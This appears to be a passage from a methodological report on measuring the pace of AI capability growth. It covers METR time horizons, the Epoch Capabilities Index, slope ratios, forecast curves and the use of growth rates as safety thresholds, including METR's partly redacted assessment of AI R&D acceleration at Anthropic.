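Evaluators can look for leaks by estimating the shift separately for each common question, then remove any that have become unusually easy. This works if only a few questions have leaked. If most have, the unaffected questions will look unusual instead.

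Another check is to compare results on public and private questions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated time horizons without the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the set. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR doubts that leaked tasks explain this gap, even though the pattern suggests a leak. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the gap came from tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. On one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation problems. METR's explanation, that the model is strong at this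 kind of problem, is plausible, but a few leaked tasks could have produced the same pattern, so a gap between public and private tasks can't prove contamination by itself.

Private questions need protection too, because evaluators have to send them to whoever runs the model. When METR tests open models through an outside provider, it requires that the provider keep no data. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight to make its index harder to game. However, outsiders can't check these questions for mistakes.

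### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's first major revision of its time-horizon tasks, in January 2026, is a good test of linking in practice because METR published results on both versions. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the description, the human time or both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, or 45% of the new set.

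METR re-scored 14 of the 33 models it had tested. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. Re-scoring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the scaffold. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks only with the old software, before their developer retired them.

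METR's post lists both estimates for seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the old margins of error. But the oldest models moved down and the newest moved up, which makes the trend between them steeper.

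| Models included | Old doubling time | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had to reuse the old scores of the three earliest models, which makes the long-run figure less reassuring. For models since 2023, METR describes progress on the new tasks as 20% more rapid, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means about 26% more doublings per year (2.8 instead of 2.2).

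The two estimates since 2023 use somewhat different sets of models, so part of the change could come from which models METR included. For the seven models in the table, a straight line through the logarithms of the old horizons gives a doubling time of about 174 days, and a line through the new ones gives about 138. That is also a fall of 21%, so the faster trend comes almost entirely from the new scores of existing models.

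The new scores could reflect the new tasks or the move from Vivaria to Inspect. METR ran three models in all four combinations of task set and software, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives each model's horizon in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
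| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes on the old software, and switching to Inspect then added only 3. For GPT-4o, either change alone would have lowered the horizon to about 6 minutes, so their effects can't be clearly separated. METR concludes that, overall, most of the changes come from the tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little comes from the software.

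The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since the old and new sets overlap heavily, the faster trend is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks than it would be if the set were entirely new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that Time Horizon 1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity.

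A statistical analysis of the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why the oldest models' horizons moved so much. The analysis let the difficulty of tasks for AI models vary freely with human time instead of assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do some 3-minute tasks can therefore do many 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. Both versions of GPT-4 had old horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty is nearly flat and a small change in success rates can change the estimated horizon a lot.

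Readers can easily mistake a revision of the tests for news about the models. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treated the faster estimates as the most important part of METR's update. It contrasted tenfold growth a year with the threefold growth implied by METR's original seven-month doubling time, though it noted that METR's choice of tasks might be responsible. But on the old tasks, models released since 2024 already had a doubling time of 109 days, which is about tenfold growth a year. Most of the contrast therefore came from using a shorter, more recent period rather than from the change in tasks.

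METR then changed its analysis in March 2026, keeping the models, tasks and answers the same. Its curve fit had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January estimates had therefore made growth look somewhat too fast.

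METR changed the tasks again in November. Analysts who want to compare GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly one week on the November set with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the earlier set need to know how the same models perform on both.

### A composite index with a new scale

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages scores on several tests. The best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis had deliberately made the index harder by replacing three tests that the top models had largely mastered with less familiar ones, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

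Replacing a few tests can cause such a drop. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, and a model scores 90% on three of them. If the evaluators replace those three with tests on which it scores 15%, its index score falls by 22.5 points.

To convert scores between the two versions, Artificial Analysis would need to run models of many different abilities on both. Adding 23 points to every new score would be wrong, because models that did badly on the old tests had fewer points to lose. For example, a model that scored 20 on the old version could not have dropped to −3 on the new one.

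The index kept changing during 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. The graders changed in August, and the September update removed GPQA Diamond and added two other tests. By late 2026 the index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis.

GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on a different version in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 9-point difference reflects both a better model and a different test, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. Comparing Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it led by 1 point that month, avoids this problem because both were scored on the same version.

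Version 5.0 also keeps a model's official total from changing because of its rivals. One of its tests reports Elo ratings, and Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in that total, even if the published rating later changes.

### What evaluators should publish with a new version

The most useful results to publish come from running the same models on the old and new versions of the tests. These models should cover a wide range of ability, so that analysts can tell whether the scale has stretched as well as shifted. If the scaffold and tasks change together, at least some models need to run in all four combinations of old and new, as in METR's comparison. This takes a lot of work, since six attempts at each of 228 tasks come to 1,368 runs per model, and checking those runs for cheating adds more.

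Evaluators should also keep the old and new scales available and calculate the growth rate on each from the same models. METR's website still shows the original time horizons next to the current ones, with a dated list of corrections. They should publish any new headline rate alongside the old-scale rate for the same period, which would have made the confusion over tenfold growth less likely. The margin of error for any comparison across versions should include the linking error.

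All settings need to stay fixed within each version of the test, including the exact questions, prompts, scaffold, token limit, grading model, statistical code and dated version of each AI model. If evaluators find a mistake, they can release a numbered correction and recalculate the old results with it. This takes much less work if they have saved the models' answers, because they can use a new grader or a corrected formula without running the models again.

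Overlapping runs are the most urgent of these because evaluators can't run a closed model on a new test once the developer has withdrawn the model. They can still recalculate a growth rate or add a missing margin of error years later.

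## From scores to a growth rate

To turn dated scores into a growth rate, analysts have to decide which models to include, what date to give each one, and what curve to fit. Analysts who agree on every score can therefore publish different rates, and the difference can be as large as the acceleration they are looking for.

### Which models count

Most published rates describe the frontier, meaning the models that had the highest score when they appeared. The table compares the frontier's growth with two developers' growth over roughly the same year, using ECI scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

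| Models | First | Last | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, any developer | GPT-5: 150.0 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 (June 2026) | 14.9 |
| OpenAI's main releases | GPT-5: 150.0 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 (July 2026) | 12.0 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | Claude Opus 4.1: 144.4 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 5: 161.6 (July 2026) | 17.7 |

Anthropic's rate is the highest partly because its Opus models started almost six points behind GPT-5 and caught up. A developer's growth rate therefore reflects both progress at the frontier and changes in how far that developer is from it.

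The frontier is also biased, because it includes only models that set a record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out after Claude Fable 5 and scored up to 1.4 points lower. A line through the record-setting models has no data point for those summer months, so the lack of a new record doesn't lower the estimated rate. Lucky scores are also more likely to set records, which makes the frontier look slightly more capable than it is.

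Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of preparing the data:

- **Best on release.** Only models that beat every earlier model count.
- **Named releases.** All the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind count, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily maximum.** Each day gets the best score available on that day.
- **Daily interpolation.** Each day gets a value on the straight line between one record and the next.

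Interpolation corrects for how often developers release models. Suppose a developer's internal capability rises steadily by 14 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average 7 points behind its internal capability. If it releases one every three months, the average gap is 1.75 points. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases therefore raises the average daily maximum by about 5 points, even though the developer isn't improving any faster. The interpolated line rises by 14 points a year under either schedule.

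### Release dates and unreleased models

Analysts usually use release dates because they are public, but a developer reaches a level of capability before it releases the model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, and normally waits six months before releasing it. If it cuts the wait to three months for the next model, that model comes out three months after its predecessor. The measured growth rate for that interval is 28 points a year, twice the true rate. A longer period of safety testing would lower the measured rate.

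The date training ended would avoid this problem, but developers often don't publish it. It can also be hard to define, since a developer may keep post-training the same base model for months and release several versions.

Public trends also leave out unreleased models. If companies began to hold back their best models, the public trend would flatten even if progress continued at the same pace, and their eventual release would look like a sudden jump. A developer can include its unreleased models in its own trend, but outsiders can't check the result without access to those models.

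### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

In a study published in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In the equations for these curves, *y* is capability, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are numbers that the fit estimates.

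| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady growth |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and growth rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises steadily |
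| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a straight line, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test. Their main measure was the typical error over the following six months.

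Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four ways of preparing the data. The reasoning split predicted best across these three metrics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, showed a one-off jump in performance and then grew about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

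The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, because nobody fitting a curve in June 2024 would have known to draw a second line for a type of model that OpenAI first released that September. The comparison is also limited because Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves to steady or accelerating growth, so only the two kinds of split line could show a slowdown.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

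*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on these tasks into human working time and finds that the horizon doubled about every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. Its individual estimates look like a single jump with no lasting change in the growth rate. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling about every five months. Three months later, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 6.2 hours. Between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 37.7 hours, the horizon doubled every six or seven months. The margins of error are wide, but this is some evidence that reasoning raised the level of performance on every metric and the growth rate on only some of them.

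The three metrics that accelerated largely cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Breakpoints and the slope ratio

A simpler way to look for acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the growth rate before it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that growth has doubled. Several estimates for 2024 are available:

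| Data | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI's original scale, models since 2023 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| ECI's original scale, with older models | – | – | 1.7 | Mid-2024 |
| Public ECI, models since December 2021 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizons | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

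The estimates on the original scale come from Ho and colleagues, and the others from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. The three ECI estimates use many of the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. In its newsletter, Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, which affect the growth rate before the breakpoint and therefore the ratio.

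The ECI's breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It may be this early because the two lines have to meet. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. These lines rose by 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, equivalent to about nine months of non-reasoning progress. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in February 2024. A method that doesn't allow jumps could therefore put the breakpoint months too early, even if nothing changed until September 2024.

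### When one model makes the difference

Suppose a developer releases eight models three months apart, each 3.5 points better than the one before. That is a growth rate of 14 points a year. The ninth model comes out three months after the eighth and is 9.3 points better, a rate of 37.2 points a year. With the breakpoint at the eighth model, the slope ratio is 37.2/14, or about 2.7.

This ratio depends on one model, and recent frontier models have 90% intervals of roughly ±3 points on the ECI. If the ninth model's true score were 3 points lower than estimated, the ratio would be 1.8, and if it were 3 points higher, the ratio would be 3.5. The ratio also depends on the model's date, since a gain of 9.3 points over eight months would have been exactly on trend.

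Later releases would show whether the ninth model was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. For each case, the table gives the average growth rate from the eighth model onwards, divided by the earlier rate.

| Models after the breakpoint | Ratio if later gains are 3.5 points | Ratio if later gains are 9.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

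The two cases look identical when the ninth model comes out. They differ clearly six months later, but a decision about the ninth model might be needed sooner.

The choice of breakpoint has a similar effect. If we put it at the seventh model instead of the eighth, the period after the break includes one ordinary gain and one large one, and the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.8. An analyst looking for the most striking breakpoint will tend to choose the one that gives the higher ratio. Anyone who reports a slope ratio, as Anthropic has done for its own models, should also report how many models came after the breakpoint and how moving the breakpoint changes the ratio.

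*TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems' taste in experimental research against that of human experts and expresses the results as a "compute multiplier". Among frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months when the analysis estimates the date of the change, but 2.3 to 4.8 months when the date is fixed in advance. The narrower interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because the fixed date came from the same data.

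The multiplier's growth also changed at GPT-5.2 when the researchers plotted it against ECI score instead of time. The ECI shows no obvious break that month, and Epoch AI fits a single line to it from September 2024 to June 2026. Research taste, as *TasteVal* measures it, may therefore have started improving faster without a matching change in general capability.

### How often the alarm is false

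Ho and colleagues tested whether this kind of method could detect a future acceleration. Their program fits two lines to the frontier, estimates the breakpoint, and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds 2. On the historical data, the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold.

They then simulated benchmark results for models whose true growth rate was known. With realistic noise, the program detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when they raised the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to the detection time.

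The figure of two to three months comes from simulations with many more data points than a single developer would have. Ho and colleagues simulated 40 to 120 new models a year, or 10 to 30 every three months. A developer that releases a model every three months would have only one in that time.

The program also often reported an acceleration when the simulated growth rate never changed. These false alarms occurred 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. One likely reason is that the program chooses its own breakpoint, so it has many chances to find a date after which a few models happened to do well.

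If growth accelerated in 20% of the periods we monitor and the program detected every case, it would raise 200 correct alarms and 304 false ones (38% of the other 800) in 1,000 periods. Only about 40% of its alarms would then be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

A poorly chosen baseline can cause the opposite mistake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that the baseline should cover a fixed period, because a baseline that keeps moving forward absorbs any gradual acceleration. If growth speeds up by 20% every year and analysts always compare it with the previous year, the slope ratio will be 1.2 each time. After five years, growth will be about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, but none of the yearly ratios will have come close to 2.

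### Did the tests change instead of the models?

Part of the 2024 acceleration may come from a change in the benchmarks. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers also released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. An index that includes more of these tests may start to measure a slightly different ability.

Suppose models improve by 4 points a year in factual knowledge and 10 in reasoning, both at a constant pace. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 5.2 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 8.8 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.7, although neither skill is improving faster.

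Benchmarks with steeper slopes have more influence on the ECI's estimates for models near their difficulty, although the ECI has no explicit weights like these. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. This could be because newer tests separate reasoning models more sharply, or because of other features of those tests.

Epoch AI's mathematics index also accelerated, even though it covers only one field and so should be less affected by a shift from knowledge to reasoning. This is some evidence that the shift doesn't fully explain the acceleration. But most of the index's benchmarks also date from 2024 or later, and a change within mathematics, from standard exercises to problems with many steps, could have a similar effect.

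WeirdML can't settle the question, because both explanations could produce the same result. If new benchmarks caused the apparent acceleration, it shouldn't appear on a single set of tasks like WeirdML. It also might not appear there if developers really did speed up progress, but mainly in the skills they trained for.

METR's time horizons are better evidence, although they could be distorted too. Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get more difficult for AI models as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, so steady progress would make horizons rise quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards. Instead, growth sped up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling about every six months. From there to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, it doubled about every three months. Even at the lower limit of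 Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the doubling time would be under five months.

Most plausibly, progress in mathematics and programming did speed up, but changes in the tests make the size of the acceleration uncertain. Epoch AI could test this by refitting the ECI using only benchmarks with many results from both before and after 2024. This would work only if those benchmarks were sound, and Zhu's similar check found signs of trouble in six of nine. The index also moved to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. All these studies came before that change, so their growth rates may change slightly when someone repeats them.

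### Has growth already passed its peak?

The opposite view is that progress is about to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve, or sigmoid, at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted this formula to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

h(t) = γ × σ(δ₁t + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. METR had found that a sigmoid's inflection point would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before publishing their paper.

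The two analyses differ partly because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. Fitting the horizon itself counts a ten-minute error equally for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, and for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Fitting the logarithm measures each error relative to the horizon, which gives the early models much more influence.

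The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors on the models they had used to fit the sigmoid, with the error measure that the fit was designed to minimise. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they had too few models for a proper test on unseen data.

New models soon provided that test. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. A curve that fits both closely must lie between these values at its inflection point in June, so its ceiling should be between about 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, already had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks, with a wide margin of error.

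Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the day after the paper appeared, and METR added the model to its results that month. The model's horizon of about 12 hours is roughly three times the sigmoid's ceiling, and even the lower limit of 5.3 hours is above that ceiling. METR had revised its tasks by then, but the revision raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites this release as the point when the forecast failed.

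The ECI shows no slowdown after June 2025 either. The frontier rose 14.7 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025, and 15.0 points a year from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which base models and reasoning follow separate sigmoids and reasoning multiplies the base model's capability. It puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then levels off. In November, METR reported a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. That figure is only approximate, but it makes a plateau starting that summer unlikely.

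These failed forecasts don't refute the paper's broader argument. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of sigmoids multiplied together can look like exponential growth, as long as a new one takes off while the previous one levels off. Growth stops only when no new technology arrives. A long exponential trend can therefore end suddenly, and extrapolating it means assuming further breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar pattern in airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

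Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they also call for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their sigmoid is a good reason to test forecasts more strictly, since it fitted past data closely but missed the next model by a factor of about three.

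Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress default to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, a trend that began in 2019 would last roughly another seven years from 2026, with a 22% chance of ending within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If we treat the faster growth since September 2024 as a separate trend, now a little over two years old, it would have slightly less than a 50% chance of ending within the next two years.

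## Growth rates as a trigger for safety decisions

Developers usually base safety thresholds on what a model can do. They name a dangerous capability, test new models for it, and strengthen their safeguards when a model comes close to having it. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer can also base a threshold on how fast models are improving, and act when improvement speeds up, regardless of what the models can do at that time.

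### Distance and speed

If the growth rate stays constant, the time until models reach a danger level is

time left = (danger level − current level) / growth rate

Suppose the best model scores 10 points below the level at which it could do serious harm. Its successors will reach that level in 8 months if scores rise by 15 points a year, or in 4 months if they rise by 30. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger gap.

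| Distance to the danger level | Time left at 15 points a year | Time left at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 10 points | 8 months | 4 months |
| 40 points | 32 months | 16 months |

Doubling the growth rate halves the time left in every row, but the time left also depends on the distance. Models that are 40 points away and gaining 30 points a year will take twice as long as models that are 10 points away and gaining 15.

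The rate may also change along the way. If it starts at 15 points a year and rises smoothly, doubling every year, models will cover the 10 points in about six and a half months instead of eight.

Knowing the growth rate helps a developer decide how early to act. A developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards has to start when its models are 7.5 points below the danger level at the slower rate, or 15 points below it at the faster one. If it keeps the 7.5-point margin after growth has doubled, it will have only three months.

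A threshold on rate alone makes more sense when nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. The main example is the automation of AI research. Models that help to build their successors could speed up research and produce better models sooner, so dangerous capabilities might appear before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. A threshold set at full automation would miss that earlier speed-up.

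### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has made a growth rate a formal criterion in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. An early version set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Such a model required at least a security standard designed to stop non-state attackers from stealing it.

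Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* quantified the acceleration in AI progress by describing AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean a doubling in either the pace at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July.

As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the policy has two routes to the threshold. One is a level: a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a rate, and it has several conditions:

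- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress "as one would see in two years at baseline".
- The comparison is both with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- AI's own research or engineering work must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so growth in staff or computing power can't be the whole cause.
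- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The condition on cause is fairly easy to meet, since AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling. The condition on the baseline is stricter than a simple before-and-after comparison. For example, growth on the public ECI nearly doubled in 2024, probably with little help from AI in the research. A developer that used the years before 2024 as its baseline would find a near-doubling in 2026 even if the growth rate hadn't changed since 2024. Using the fastest earlier period as the baseline avoids this false alarm.

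### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, a version of the ECI that it fits largely to internal benchmarks. Those benchmarks can stay useful after public tests saturate, and Anthropic can run them on models it hasn't released. But outsiders can't refit the index or check whether the internal tasks resemble the public ones.

This makes the link between the two indices weak. Both combine many benchmarks into one number, but an AECI point is not necessarily the same size as an ECI point. A slope ratio avoids this problem because dividing one rate by another cancels the unit. However, the ratio still depends on how the scale is spaced. If the internal benchmarks stretch the upper end of the scale, Anthropic's recent models will seem to have gained more than they would on the public index.

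The two indices differ on the past year. The public frontier shows no obvious change in growth rate in late 2025, whereas METR estimates that growth on the AECI nearly doubled around then. Part of the difference is that the public frontier combines all developers, and Anthropic's Opus models were catching up with it. The AECI data also include unreleased models. Outsiders would need scores for the same models on both indices to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of benchmarks.

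### Slope ratios in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's capabilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic used AECI trends in several of its 2026 cards.

To assess Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

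Mythos Preview was therefore in almost the same position as the hypothetical ninth model in the previous section. Its jump could be the start of faster growth or the result of one unusually large or successful training run.

Opus 4.7 looks like evidence for a one-off jump, but Anthropic pointed out that it doesn't directly affect the slope ratio. The calculation uses only frontier models, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. This restriction is reasonable for measuring the best that Anthropic can build, but it means that a model on the old trend can't lower the ratio if it comes out after a stronger one. The ratio will still fall eventually if no model sets a new record.

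Anthropic published several more estimates between August and November, and METR calculated two of its own.

| Source | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|
| August Risk Report, public version | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August Risk Report, METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
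| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 |

These figures don't show acceleration falling after August and then recovering. METR calculated the 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change before finished models do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the estimate for Opus 5.5 as a lower limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because its data include newer, unreleased models.

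The August figures also show how awkward an exact cut-off is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. The public version gave readers the impression of a clearer gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right because nobody can measure the ratio precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

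### What METR could see and publish

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR much more data than outside evaluators usually receive. According to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR saw:

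- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and their marking guides;
- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and on its training compute;
- figures for staff numbers, lines of code and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI systems had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes. It could therefore check Anthropic's analysis of the scores more thoroughly than the scores themselves.

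METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up.

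Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Without the missing evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they would have weighed it the same way. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

### A ratio of 1.9

METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

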